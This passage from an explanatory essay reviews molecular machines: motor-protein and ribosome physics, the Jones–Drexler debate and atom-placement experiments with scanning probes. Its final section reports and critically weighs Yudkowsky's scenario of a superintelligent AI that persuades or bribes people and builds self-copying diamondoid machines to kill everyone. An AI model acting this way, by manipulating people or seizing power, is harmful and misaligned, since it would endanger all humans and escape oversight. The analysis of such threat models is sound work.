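| 2 | 150 | 21 milliseconds | 3.8 kT |
| 4 | 32 | 47 milliseconds | 7.3 kT |
| 6 | 6.6 | 100 milliseconds | 8.6 kT |
| 7 | 3.0 | 150 milliseconds | 6.8 kT |

*Own calculations from curves that Karnawat and colleagues fitted to their data, assuming one ATP per step in either direction.*

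Under a load of about 6 to 8 pN, forward and backward steps become equally common and kinesin stalls. *Energetic costs, precision, and efficiency of a biological motor in cargo transport* (2017) explains that kinesin still consumes fuel and gives off heat while stalled.

Kinesin's backward steps are far more common than exact reversals of its forward steps would be, because they happen in a different way. *Backstepping Mechanism of Kinesin-1* proposes that kinesin slips back after failing to step forward in time, then grips the track again. An exact reversal would remake the ATP and happen less than once in a hundred million steps at low load (own calculation).

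To test what the fuel contributes, Karnawat and colleagues also replaced ATP with a similar molecule that kinesin splits slowly. At high concentrations of this substitute, kinesin still walked, but the ratio at low load fell from 100:1 to 3:1. They propose that kinesin spent too long in a state where the neck linker had not yet folded, so the loose head could bind behind as well as in front. Kinesin's direction therefore depends on the timing of its chemical reactions as well as the energy they supply.

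Jones cites ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes ATP, as evidence that using random motion can be very efficient, and puts its efficiency above 95%. But kinesin, which also uses random motion, turns at most about half its fuel energy into work, so using random motion does not guarantee high efficiency.

### How the ribosome avoids mistakes

The ribosome builds a protein by adding amino acids one at a time, in an order set by a strand of messenger RNA. Molecules called transfer RNAs bring the amino acids, and the ribosome has to accept the transfer RNA that matches the next three letters of the strand.

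A wrong carrier with a near match binds only a few kT more weakly than the right one. *Many will enter, few will win* estimates that this difference alone would give an error rate above 5%, because several near matches compete for each place. For even half of all 300-unit proteins to be made without a fault, the error rate would have to be below about 0.2%.

The ribosome does much better by checking the match twice. A carrier arrives with a molecule of GTP, a fuel similar to ATP. The ribosome rejects most poor matches before splitting the GTP. After splitting it, the ribosome can still reject the carrier before adding its amino acid. If the checks are independent and each lets through a fraction f of the wrong carriers, together they let through f². A difference of 4.6 kT gives f = 1/100, so two checks would reduce errors to 1 in 10,000 (own calculation).

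This process, called kinetic proofreading, needs fuel for much the same reason that kinesin does. Splitting GTP is practically irreversible. If it were easily reversible, wrong carriers could enter at the second stage and avoid the first check. *A recent intermezzo at the Ribosome Club* explains that the energy available from GTP sets an upper limit on accuracy, however many checks the ribosome makes. In bacteria, the ratio of GTP to its products is about a billion times its equilibrium value, which corresponds to roughly 21 kT per molecule (own calculation).

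The enzymes that load amino acids onto their carriers also correct mistakes. With all these checks, about 1 in 10,000 amino acids is wrong, according to *Translational Fidelity during Bacterial Stresses and Host Interactions*. *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases* cites rates as high as 1 in 1,000 and says that about 15% of average-length proteins contain an error. The same paper gives an error rate of about 1 in 10⁸ for DNA copying, including correction and repair. Drexler set that rate for a minimal assembler.

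Without selection or checking, an arm would need a stiffness of about 8 N/m to limit errors to 1 in 10,000 with a tolerance of 0.1 nm, roughly 200 times that of a protein-like bar the size of Drexler's arm (own calculation). Selection and checking therefore let soft machines be more accurate than their stiffness alone would allow.

But the ribosome has an easier task than a machine building diamond. It has to choose the right amino acid, but it always adds it to the end of a chain. A machine building diamond uses few kinds of parts but has to place each one at the right site among many. Proofreading also requires a stage at which parts bind weakly enough to come off again, and a misplaced carbon pair binds too strongly to bare diamond for that.

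### What the argument establishes

Jones's reasoning can be taken to support three claims: that soft machines work well in water, that rigid machines fail in water, and that rigid machines fail everywhere.

Cells show that soft machines work well in water, but engineers are much worse than cells at making them. Jones wrote in 2009 that copying how cells reproduce themselves seemed quite out of reach. Synthetic machines are also hard to control individually. *Welcome to the machine* (Ball, 2010) describes a molecular "elevator" that moves to its lower floor when acid is added. At any moment most of the elevators are on the correct floor, but heat can move any one of them to the wrong one.

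The claim that rigid machines fail in water is plausible, though thermal shaking and drag are not the main reasons. Water does not increase the thermal displacement of a part held in place. If Drexler's arm moved through water at 1 cm/s, the drag would be about 5 pN, which would bend it by only 0.0002 nm. Overcoming this drag would take about 0.05 picowatts, half of what the arm is expected to lose to its own friction (own calculations).

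Chemical reactions and adhesion are more serious problems. At 300 K, a water molecule resting on the bare (001) face of diamond would react with it in about a quarter of a microsecond (own calculation from Tran and Righi's energy barrier). In the body, proteins stick to most surfaces. A machine fully covered in hydrogen might survive in water, but it could hardly use exposed reactive tools to build diamond there.

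Biology uses some familiar mechanical forms. In the Nottingham debate, John Storrs Hall of Nanorex observed that cats and dogs have no wheels, but bacteria have propellers, motors and shafts that carry torque. He took this as a sign that nanoscale physics favours mechanical engineering. Freitas and Merkle make a similar argument. These examples show that a shaft can be useful at this scale, but the shafts are made of flexible protein, so they provide little evidence about how diamond would behave.

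Jones told the Nottingham audience that his argument against rigid machines applied to "300 K and with water around" and was not a universal statement about the nanoscale. Replying on his blog to an email from Drexler, he said he would not exclude the possibility that such machines would work in an ultra-high vacuum at 3 K. The chemist David Leigh made a broader claim in Scientific American, that conditions at the nanoscale basically rule out the engineering processes developed over the past 5,000 years.

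Drexler's arm, in a vacuum but at room temperature, falls between these two environments. A reader of Jones's blog raised a similar case, a room-temperature device that is dry inside and wet outside. Jones replied that proteins would stick to the outside and clog the valves and filters. That is a strong objection to a medical robot, but a factory would not have to operate in blood. It would still have to bring in raw material without letting in contaminants.

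One rigid machine is a counterexample to the broadest claim, that all nanoscale machines must work as cells do. In the Nottingham debate, David Forrest of the Foresight Institute described an electric motor built by Alex Zettl's group, in which a voltage turns a gold plate mounted on nested carbon nanotubes. The motor is a few hundred nanometres across and does not place atoms, but it turns without relying on random motion.

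Jones's argument is therefore good evidence for using soft machines in water, but it says little about a sealed vacuum at room temperature.

### Drexler's replies

Drexler does not dispute the value of learning from cells. In his letter to Physics World, he says that he and Jones disagree about whether later machines could differ from biology as much as a jet aircraft differs from a bird.

Drexler (2009), in *Motors, Brownian Motors, and Brownian Mechanosynthesis*, accepts that all known biological motors are Brownian and that this suits soft machines. He explains that a chemical force acting over 0.1 nm can drive steps longer than 1 nm, because heat moves the part and the force only has to hold it in place at the end. But he denies that every nanoscale motor must work this way, and offers the electric motor in *Nanosystems* as a counterexample.

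He adds that a 2008 paper in Physical Review Letters apparently rediscovered the motor's principle independently and simulated one version atom by atom. That is progress on the motor, though Jones later said he knew of none. But simulating one version does not show that the complete design in *Nanosystems* would work.

Drexler also argues that mechanosynthesis need not use motors. A machine could restrict a reactive molecule to the right path and let random thermal motion move it along. When the molecule reached its target, the reaction would lock it in place. Engineers could therefore combine the two approaches, for example by using a fairly rigid guide to steer a part that moves at random.

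### What evolution shows

Jones argues that billions of years of evolution have highly optimised life for nanoscale physics. In Physics World, he accepts that evolution may not always find the best solution, but says he would be very surprised if engineers could do better.

According to Jones, Drexler objects that evolution could never test machines that work without water. Jones answers that a design can only be optimal for a particular environment, and that the best design for warm water is not the best for a cold vacuum. The reply is fair, but it also limits his argument, because success in water is then weak evidence of what works best in a vacuum.

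Evolution also has constraints that engineers do not. It builds on what already exists, and each intermediate form has to survive. A diamondoid factory would be useless until it had a sealed chamber, reactive tools and a clean supply of parts, so natural selection would be unlikely to produce one even if the finished factory worked very well.

Organisms make hard minerals, such as those in bone and shell, but build their molecular motors from protein. This is some evidence that flexible parts are better for moving machinery in water. It may also reflect how cells manufacture things, since genes can specify the order of amino acids in a protein but not the position of each atom in a mineral. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

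### Which tasks suit each approach

Drexler's arm would be much faster and stronger than the protein machines in cells, if it worked as calculated.

| | Protein machine | Drexler's arm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 800 nm/s (kinesin) | 1 cm/s |
| Force | 7 pN (kinesin) | 1,000 pN |
| Operations per second | About 20 (ribosome) | 1 million |
| Errors per operation | 1 in 10,000 (ribosome) | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
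| Energy per operation | 21 kT of fuel (kinesin) | 24 kT lost to friction |

*The ribosome's speed is a rounded textbook value for bacteria. The arm's energy figure is an own calculation and excludes the energy of the chemical reaction.*

Soft machines are the obvious choice inside the body because they already work in warm, salty water full of proteins, and Jones expects their most compelling uses to be in medicine. Self-assembly also suits products that need huge numbers of small, similar structures at low cost, such as materials for batteries and solar cells.

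Self-assembly is less good at controlling size and overall shape. Jones's example is vesicles, hollow spheres that form when certain molecules come together in water. The process doesn't strongly favour any one size, so vesicles usually vary widely. Researchers have made them more uniform by first laying out the material in patches of equal size, which adds information from outside the process.

Rigid machines would be better suited to making dense, strongly bonded solids. Making these solids may require reactive tools that water would destroy and a force of a nanonewton, about 140 times the force that stalls kinesin (own calculation). Rigid parts could also work in places too hot or dry for most proteins. Jones argues on Soft Machines that information processing, energy and medicine will matter more than manufacturing objects, and that diamond's strength is less useful in those fields. If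 he is right, rigid machines could be possible but matter less economically than their supporters expect.

### Getting from soft to hard

Jones agrees with Drexler that soft machines should come first. But he wrote on his blog, Soft Machines, that he did not see how the later transition to hard machines could happen, because the two kinds need incompatible environments and design principles.

The problem is most severe where the two technologies meet, because proteins need water to fold and move properly and exposed diamond tools cannot tolerate it. A protein machine would have to build the first rigid machine without the reactions that make rigid machines attractive, and something would then have to dry, seal and power the new machine.

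Intermediate materials might make the change more gradual. Chris Phoenix suggested building solids from chosen parts in a liquid, or folding long molecules into shape and then bonding them together permanently. Philip Moriarty replied that every such system would have its own difficult surface chemistry. Drexler's 2015 design is similar to Phoenix's suggestions, with a machine that activates chosen sites for building blocks drifting in liquid. Neither the suggestions nor the 2015 design includes a route from these materials to a diamondoid factory.

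Supporters have acknowledged the gap. Nearly seven years after a 2007 roadmap for the field, James Lewis of the Foresight Institute wrote that there had been substantial progress on soft machines, especially those built from DNA. But he said nobody had published a detailed path from these machines to making and breaking strong bonds with atomic precision, and then to general-purpose factories. AI can now design new proteins, but better proteins alone do not provide that path.

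Jones's objection applies to Drexler's route but does not show that rigid machines are impossible. Freitas and Merkle would avoid the transition by starting with scanning probe microscopes, which can already hold a sharp tip over a single atom in a vacuum. Their route depends on whether such a microscope can carry out the required reactions reliably and at room temperature.

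## What atom-placing experiments show at different temperatures

Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning probe microscopes since 1990, when Don Eigler arranged xenon atoms on nickel with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An STM senses a surface by measuring the tiny current between the surface and a very close tip. Xenon binds only weakly to nickel, and machine parts would need much stronger bonds. Sugimoto (2009), in *Atom Manipulation on Semiconductor Surfaces*, explains that most atom-moving experiments need low temperatures because heat makes atoms wander across the surface or leave it.

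### Moving silicon and tin atoms

In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University pulled chosen atoms out of a silicon surface at about 80 K. They lowered the tip of an atomic force microscope onto an atom until it came away, breaking at least three covalent bonds, which are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. They put an atom back by lowering the tip over the hole. Oyabu, Custance and colleagues (2006) stress in *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* that the process was purely mechanical, with no voltage between tip and surface. According to Sugimoto, the same technique soon worked at room temperature.

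The Osaka group then wrote "Sn", the chemical symbol for tin, at room temperature by making tin atoms in a germanium surface trade places with their neighbours. The letters took more than 120 swaps and nine hours, or about four and a half minutes per swap (own calculation).

The letters lasted because the surface held the tin atoms firmly. An undisturbed tin atom jumped less than once in 20 days on average, which implies an energy barrier of at least 1.1 eV. The tip's attraction lowered this barrier for one chosen atom. In related experiments on silicon, a pull of about half a nanonewton lowered the barrier enough for heat to carry the atom into the next site. The method therefore used heat, which was also a source of error.

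In 2008, the group began swapping atoms between the tip and the surface, again at room temperature. Abe and Sugimoto say in *"Atomic Pen" Performed with Force Microscopy* that they found the effect by accident, when a tip picked up atoms during imaging. Gently pressing a silicon-coated tip onto a tin atom made the tin trade places with a silicon atom from the tip. The group wrote "Si" this way in an hour and a half. NIMS's *A new manipulation method based on atomic force microscopy* (2008) explains that the tip atom and the surface atom briefly form a pair, whose mechanical properties control the exchange. A University of Basel group later built a structure of single atoms on an insulating surface at room temperature, according to Foresight Institute's *building atom by atom on insulator at room temperature*.

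These experiments show that heat does not always prevent people from placing strongly bonded atoms one at a time. They are much weaker evidence that people could build machine parts this way, because each atom in the Osaka patterns went into an existing site in a flat surface, where its neighbours helped to guide it, and nothing grew upwards.

### Why a large microscope holds still

A microscope is easier to keep steady than a nanoscale arm because stiffness grows with size. A bar with the same proportions as the 100 nm diamond bar, which has a stiffness of 42 N/m, but 1 cm long and made of a material a tenth as stiff, would have a stiffness of about 400,000 N/m. Heat would move its end by only 0.0001 nm (own calculation).

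The most flexible large part of the Osaka microscope was the cantilever that carried the tip. In the 2008 work its stiffness was 49 N/m, only twice that of Drexler's arm. But a cantilever is tens of times stiffer sideways than towards and away from the surface (own estimate from typical dimensions), so it kept the tip over the right atom.

Large instruments have more trouble with drift, the slow movement of a part from its intended position. A steel part 1 cm long grows by about 0.1 nm when it warms by a thousandth of a degree (own calculation). The piezoelectric crystals that move the tip also creep after each adjustment. Unlike vibration, which is fast and random, drift is slow enough to measure and correct. The Osaka group repeatedly located a chosen atom, predicted the drift and compensated for it, which kept the tip's sideways position within 0.01 nm of its target.

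Cooling reduces thermal vibration, and it also reduces drift because most materials near 4 K hardly expand or contract as their temperature changes. A nanoscale arm is too short to drift much, but it would vibrate far more than a microscope.

### Moriarty's objection

Philip Moriarty, who works with these microscopes at the University of Nottingham, objected that experimenters did not know what was on the end of their tips. His group (Sweetman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2011) flipped tilted pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by forming a single bond with each. In GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said that building objects atom by atom would require researchers to know, control and restore the chemistry at the tip's end.

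An ordinary tip ends in a cluster of atoms whose arrangement is uncertain and can change whenever it touches something. In the Osaka experiments, only 29% of the tips could swap atoms with the surface. Some of those deposited only silicon, some only tin, and some alternated between the two. Gently touching the surface could turn one type of tip into another, but Sugimoto reports that the group had no systematic way to make the type it wanted. Depositing a silicon atom also changed the tip, which then needed further scanning to recover.

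Moriarty made a related criticism of Freitas's plan for attaching a designed tool molecule to a microscope, which was to grow a diamond crystal around the molecule as a handle. Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* reports the debate, in which Jones judged that the crystal would probably not grow into the required shape. As an alternative, Freitas proposed pressing a broken tip onto the molecule and letting bonds form at random, but he acknowledged that this would make an inferior tool, with poor control over its position and stiffness. Moriarty expected errors of at least an atomic diameter, far too large for placing carbon pairs.

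About 15 years after Eigler's experiment, Moriarty wrote on Soft Machines that nobody had demonstrated a single mechanosynthetic step from *Nanosystems*. He did not think the idea broke physical law. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said Drexler had chosen his material carefully and cleverly, but rejected the claim that the method would extend to practically every element. He told GiveWell that silicon looked more promising than diamond-like materials because large, flat, nearly flawless silicon surfaces are easier to prepare.

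### How inverted-mode STM works

CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company behind Freitas and Merkle's recent experiments, has since developed a method, also using silicon, that largely answers Moriarty's objection. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method reverses the usual roles of probe and sample. The moving probe is broad and flat, and the sharp points are molecules standing on the sample.

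1. The team etches a silicon pyramid about 0.2 mm tall on a small chip and heats it to 1,200 °C in an ultra-high vacuum for about five minutes. This cleans and blunts the peak, leaving a flat crystal terrace tens of nanometres across. The terrace is the building site, and for most of the work the team covers it with hydrogen.
2. Specially made molecules go onto a flat silicon sample, spaced well apart. Each has a rigid cage of carbon atoms and one germanium atom, three legs that bond to the sample, and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine.
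3. The chip scans across the sample. Whenever it passes over an upright molecule, current flows through the molecule's narrow head and produces an image of the chip's own surface.
4. Raising the voltage to about 4 V knocks off the iodine and leaves a carbon atom with an unused bond. The molecule is now a reactive tool.
5. The operator lines up the tool with a target on the chip, sets the voltage to zero and brings the two surfaces together. If nothing happens, the next approach goes 0.05 nm deeper.
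6. The chip moves to a fresh molecule, which produces a new image of the same spot and can carry out the next reaction there.

Chemists set the tool's structure before the experiment begins. The image shows whether a molecule is standing properly and whether it still has its cap. Ultraviolet light, which is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, produces the same change in the image, which is good evidence that the team is reading the tool's state correctly. A spent tool does not need to be restored because another is nearby. Reheating a chip at least a dozen times still gave a clean surface.

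Only some of the molecules produce a good image of a hydrogen-covered chip, and the team does not yet know why. Molecules with the same cap can produce different images, and some molecules break during use. The instrument also measures the chip's movement more accurately than the distance between the reacting atoms.

### Removing hydrogen

Barrera and colleagues first used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon at 4.4 K. The tool binds hydrogen about 2 eV more strongly than silicon does, but an energy barrier prevents the transfer while the surfaces are far apart. In their calculations, the barrier is about 1.2 eV when the gap is 0.1 nm too wide, and it vanishes when the gap closes. Ordinary chemistry relies on heat to get atoms over energy barriers, but heat at 4.4 K could not push an atom over a 1.2 eV barrier, so the microscope removes the barrier by bringing the surfaces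 closer together.

The tool removed one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. According to the supplementary data from Barrera and colleagues, 20 of those removals were on target and seven took an atom from the wrong place. When the team tried to remove a second hydrogen atom across the trough from the first, all 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 of them hit the target. The chance of making the intended pair of bare sites without correction was therefore about 63% (own calculation).

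In the one outright failure, the tool broke between approaches. The next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area, so the team had to coat the chip again.

Heat is very unlikely to have caused the seven misses. Neighbouring hydrogen atoms along a row are about 0.38 nm apart, and even a tool with a sideways stiffness of only 1 N/m would vibrate by roughly 0.01 nm at 4.4 K, including zero-point motion (own calculations). Poor alignment is a more likely cause. A bare site can also move to the other silicon atom in the same pair while the microscope is scanning, and the operator can sometimes use this effect to move it back.

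Despite the misses, this closely resembles the hydrogen-removal step proposed for building diamond. Moriarty's complaint that nobody had demonstrated even one such step is out of date, although the surface was silicon, not diamond.

### Placing carbon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool to add material at 4 K. They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, then pressed the tool's two-carbon head against the two bare sites. One carbon atom bonded to the silicon, and when the surfaces separated, the bond between the head and the tool's germanium atom broke. The two-carbon unit then tipped over and bonded to the other bare site.

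A tool could also add its two carbon atoms to a unit already in place, forming a carbon–carbon bond and a four-carbon chain. The team built two chains side by side to test whether such steps could be done one after another.

| Structure after the step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Two units side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
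| One unit extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Both units extended to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

*Results from Cowie and colleagues. Each yield counts only attempts that started from the correct earlier structure.*

At these yields, about 70% of attempts at the whole four-step sequence would succeed without repairs. The team also placed nine two-carbon units in an X. With a 93% yield for each unit, the chance of nine successes in a row is slightly better than even (own calculations). The pattern therefore demonstrates control, but it does not imply a much lower error rate than the table does.

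The evidence for what the team made comes mostly from images, which match simulated images of the intended structures and differ from those of known defects. One feature predicted for the four-carbon chain did not appear, which the team attributes to limited resolution. The chain's calculated energy is more than 2 eV below that of any alternative arrangement the team considered. Together, this evidence is strong. The two-carbon units survived for days to weeks at 4 K, but we can infer little from this about how long they would last when warm.

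The results also show that a designer who relied on calculated bond energies alone might reject a tool that works. For the tool to leave its carbon behind, the germanium–carbon bond has to break before the new silicon–carbon bond does. Calculations on small model molecules gave strengths of 5.200 eV for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 eV for the silicon–carbon bond, which slightly favours the silicon–carbon bond breaking first. In practice, the tool released its carbon more than 90% of the time.

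Biostasis argues that such results turn two of Smalley's objections into design problems: that tools' "fingers" are too fat, and that tools would never release their atoms. This is right for these particular reactions, but others may still fail for either reason.

### Bare silicon and a redesigned tool

The same tool was much less predictable on silicon with no hydrogen coating. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) aimed it at the centre of a pair of silicon atoms, and it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Even when the carbon stayed, it could settle in any of three positions.

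On hydrogen-covered silicon, only the two prepared sites can readily bond to the carbon, whereas on bare silicon every nearby atom is reactive. The microscope positioned the tool with similar precision in both cases, so most of the improvement from 54% to 93% probably came from the hydrogen blocking the other sites. Building diamond would require a similar way to protect every part of the growing surface except the intended site.

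Because the outcomes were split so evenly, the team could aim for a particular arrangement through only about five steps in a row. The team then redesigned the tool so that it would remove silicon every time. Replacing the germanium atom with carbon strengthened the bond holding the two-carbon head by about 0.3 eV, and shorter legs reduced the number of ways the molecule could attach to the sample. A silicon atom at the surface has three bonds to its neighbours, each only about half as strong as the bond to the tool, and they can break one after another.

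Changing one atom in the tool's cage, along with its legs, made an unreliable tool very selective. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, and never left its carbon behind.

A hundred successes in a row is a small sample for judging a manufacturing process, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than the 1 in 10⁸ that Drexler allowed for a minimal assembler would take about 300 million attempts without a failure (own calculations, at 95% confidence).

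### What went wrong

Cowie and colleagues analysed 351 attempts to place carbon, of which 24 failed (own count). In nine of the failures, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surrounding surface and so could not deliver its carbon. They suggest three possible causes: the tool bent sideways, the hydrogen tunnelled across to it, or the operator did not position the tool accurately enough.

The tool's sideways flexibility is the suspected source of error that matters most for judging rigid machinery. At 4 K, heat would make even a soft tool vibrate very little, but a nearby hydrogen atom could still pull it steadily to one side as the tool approached. At room temperature, the same softness would also allow much larger vibrations. The tool stands on flexible legs, so it could easily be the softest part between two very stiff pieces of silicon, and a better microscope would not make it stiffer.

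Crowding also caused the team to repeatedly produce the same unwanted structure while trying to complete the second four-carbon chain. The tool may have bonded to the finished chain nearby, or the new chain may have done so before it could settle. Peng and colleagues' simulations of filling gaps on diamond pointed to a similar difficulty. The confidence intervals are wide, so the drop in yield to 84% could partly be chance, but the recurring by-product suggests that dense structures are harder to build.

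Eleven failures, 3% of all attempts, produced one-off structures that the team could not explain. Nobody knows which barrier or tolerance a factory designer would have to improve to prevent them.

The perfect scores for removing silicon also leave out some errors. A single approach sometimes dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface and could move. Blue and colleagues found one such atom and removed it with another tool, a simple form of error correction. They then removed about ten silicon atoms in an L shape at 77 K, but the surface did not always keep its new shape. A hole left by one missing atom switched between several forms even at 4 K, and atoms beside neighbouring holes sometimes rearranged into pairs.

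### From 77 K to room temperature

The 77 K result is encouraging about vibration. Warming from 4 to 77 K multiplies thermal displacement by up to 4.4, yet the redesigned tool never failed to remove silicon at 77 K. Warming from 77 to 300 K only doubles the displacement again.

But doubling the displacement can greatly increase errors, and heat also speeds up unwanted reactions. The table shows both effects for a tool with an assumed sideways stiffness of 1 N/m. CBN's tools could be stiffer or less stiff than this.

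| Temperature | Typical displacement | Chance of being nearer the next hydrogen site | Barrier needed for a structure to last about an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 K | 0.007 nm | Practically zero | 0.01 eV |
| 77 K | 0.033 nm | 1 in 30 million | 0.25 eV |
| 300 K | 0.064 nm | 1 in 90 | 1 eV |

*Own calculations. The displacement is classical and in one direction. The chance is for straying 0.19 nm or more in any direction at a given moment. The last column assumes 10¹³ attempts per second and ignores tunnelling.*

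A stiffer tool could solve the vibration problem. With a stiffness of 5 N/m, the chance of the tool being nearer the wrong site at 300 K would fall to about 2 in 10 billion (own calculation). Diamond would require tighter tolerances because its surface atoms are about a third closer together than silicon's.

Extra stiffness would not change the last column. A rearrangement with a barrier between about 0.25 and 1 eV would probably go unnoticed in an hour at 77 K, yet could ruin the structure within an hour at room temperature. Blue and colleagues expect outcomes to differ between temperatures because surface atoms move. The tin letters lasted at room temperature because their barrier was at least 1.1 eV. Cold tests alone don't show that a carbon chain or an exposed tool would last there too.

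Heat would make the tool less selective. At 4 K, the tool has to come so close to a hydrogen atom that the barrier to reaction practically disappears. At 300 K, heat could carry the atom across a barrier of 0.5 eV within microseconds, so the tool would react from further away, perhaps with a neighbour of the intended atom. Operators who spend seconds or minutes on each approach would give such reactions plenty of time to happen, while a fast machine would give them less.

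Some steps of the method already take place above room temperature. The team applies the hydrogen coating at 330 °C and evaporates the capped tools at 39 °C onto an unchilled sample, so the starting materials survive at room temperature for at least a short time. The uncertain steps are those involving uncapped tools, bare sites and half-finished structures. Cold surfaces inside the microscope also freeze out stray gas, so a warm instrument would need another way to keep these reactive parts clean.

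The Osaka group placed strongly bonded atoms at room temperature, but with tips it could not fully control. CBN has used designed tools to carry out several kinds of reaction, but only at temperatures up to 77 K in these papers. Repeating CBN's hydrogen-removal and carbon-placement trials at 150, 200 and 300 K would directly test whether its tools also work at room temperature. If errors rose gradually with temperature, vibration would be a likely cause, whereas a sudden rise at one temperature would point to a particular unwanted reaction.

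### What the experiments have not produced

The longest carbon chain built in CBN's experiments has four atoms and lies on silicon. The experiments have not produced diamond parts, moving machines or a nanoscale arm. A full-sized microscope did all the positioning, so the results do not test Drexler's arm, its joints or its base.

Each tool also works only once. After it gives up its carbon or picks up an atom, the operator moves to another molecule that chemists made in advance. CBN has not yet demonstrated the recharging and tool-making that Freitas and Merkle's toolset requires. The experiments are also slow. The Osaka group took four and a half minutes per swap, about 270 million times the microsecond that Drexler's arm would need per operation (own calculation), and CBN's operators also stop to take images between approaches.

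The low-temperature results come from a single company that hopes to commercialise the technique and keeps the underlying data private. The evidence would be considerably stronger if another laboratory reproduced the results.

In 2014, Moriarty told GiveWell that, on an optimistic view, microscopes might be able to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years. CBN's short chains and shallow pits are early steps in that direction. Biostasis reports that CBN's next experiments involve carbon groups that also contain hydrogen. Some of these groups have two different ends, so the tool will have to control which way round they attach as well as where.

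## How these limits affect the speed at which an AI could build molecular machines

CBN needed dozens of researchers and a microscope cooled to 4 K to make four-carbon chains. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect a far more capable designer to progress from there to working machines very quickly. The speed depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking and how much is running experiments and building with slow tools.

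### The scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, described the best-known scenario of an AI building molecular machines in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The AI "emails some DNA sequences" to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form "a first-stage nanofactory", which builds "diamondoid bacteria". These copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike all at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

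An older version, quoted in a discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, has more stages. The AI first works out how to predict protein shapes. It then orders proteins that act as "an acoustically controlled equivalent of an artificial ribosome" and uses them to build a second stage of machinery. The second stage builds a third, which builds diamondoid machines.

AI has since made great progress on the first step. *AGI Ruin* points out that people used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that this objection became rarer after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. AI can now design new proteins as well. Both versions of the scenario name the later stages but include no designs for them.

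Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more cautious account in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a machine can be physically possible and still beyond the first superhuman AIs. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could build one, because the task seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and testing need not take very long. They say their wider argument doesn't depend on this guess, and the book's takeover story leaves out atomically precise manufacturing.

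### Copying in the open air

A diamondoid "bacterium" would have to do much more than a factory in a laboratory. It would need to keep a clean vacuum inside and build a copy of itself while floating in air or blood.

Sunlight could supply the energy for a machine to copy itself. Turning carbon dioxide into a solid diamond cube 1 micrometre across takes at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ J, and full sunlight delivers about 10⁻⁹ watts to one face of such a cube. At 10% efficiency, a machine of that size would collect enough energy for a copy in about 20 minutes (own calculation). By this estimate, sunlight could support the hourly population doubling described in *If Anyone Builds It*, at least around midday.

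Getting clean raw material is a harder problem. Air contains about 500 oxygen molecules for every molecule of carbon dioxide, and oxygen reacts with bare diamond almost on contact. To reach the impurity level Drexler proposed, one part in 10¹⁵, the intake would have to select carbon dioxide over oxygen by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷ (own calculation).

One online critic of self-copying machines argues that without liquid inside, their parts would clump together, and that a vacuum would inevitably leak as molecules passed in and out. The critic also argues that controlled chemistry would need flexible, enzyme-like molecules, because a rigid tool cannot detect whether a reaction has happened. Any machine with enzymes would then need most of the equipment of a living cell, which would make the rigid parts redundant.

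Defenders reply that the critic doesn't address calculations in *Nanosystems* on several of these points. They also say a machine that chooses reaction sites by position has less need for the selective catalysts that cells use.

The objection about leaks is strong for a machine in air or blood, but much weaker for a factory inside a laboratory vacuum chamber, where large pumps can maintain the vacuum. The claim about clumping goes too far, because surfaces that are hard to pull apart can still slide easily. CBN's tools are evidence that enzymes aren't needed, since a molecule with a rigid cage removed hydrogen in 27 of 28 trials. But the team checked each reaction by taking a microscope image, and an arm 100 nm long would have no microscope.

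### One failure or one success

A computational physicist who reviewed the research on diamond mechanosynthesis argues that a single unworkable step would stop the whole project. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, write that a thousand paths may fail but "it only takes one success".

Both can be right. A particular design fails if any essential step fails, but a designer with several options for each step can replace the ones that don't work. If a machine needs n steps, each with m independent options, and each option has a chance p of working, the chance of finding a complete set is

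[1 − (1 − p)^m]^n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design has 20 steps and that each option for a step has a 50% chance of working. A single design with one option per step then has about a one-in-a-million chance of working. With ten options per step, the chance of finding at least one that works for every step is 98% (own calculations). An AI that could generate thousands of designs would therefore have a real advantage.

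The formula assumes that options fail independently, but a shared problem such as stray oxygen could ruin ten tools that might otherwise fail for different reasons. The designer also has to find out which options work.

The same physicist wrote that placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had proved too hard. CBN has since done it reliably on silicon, so this part of the argument is out of date, although nobody has done it on diamond.

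### What an AI could calculate in advance

No designer can change the thermal energy at a given temperature, but some of its effects are easy to predict.

| Limit | How well theory predicts it | What an AI could do before any experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal displacement | Within about 10% in a careful test | Calculate it for any known stiffness |
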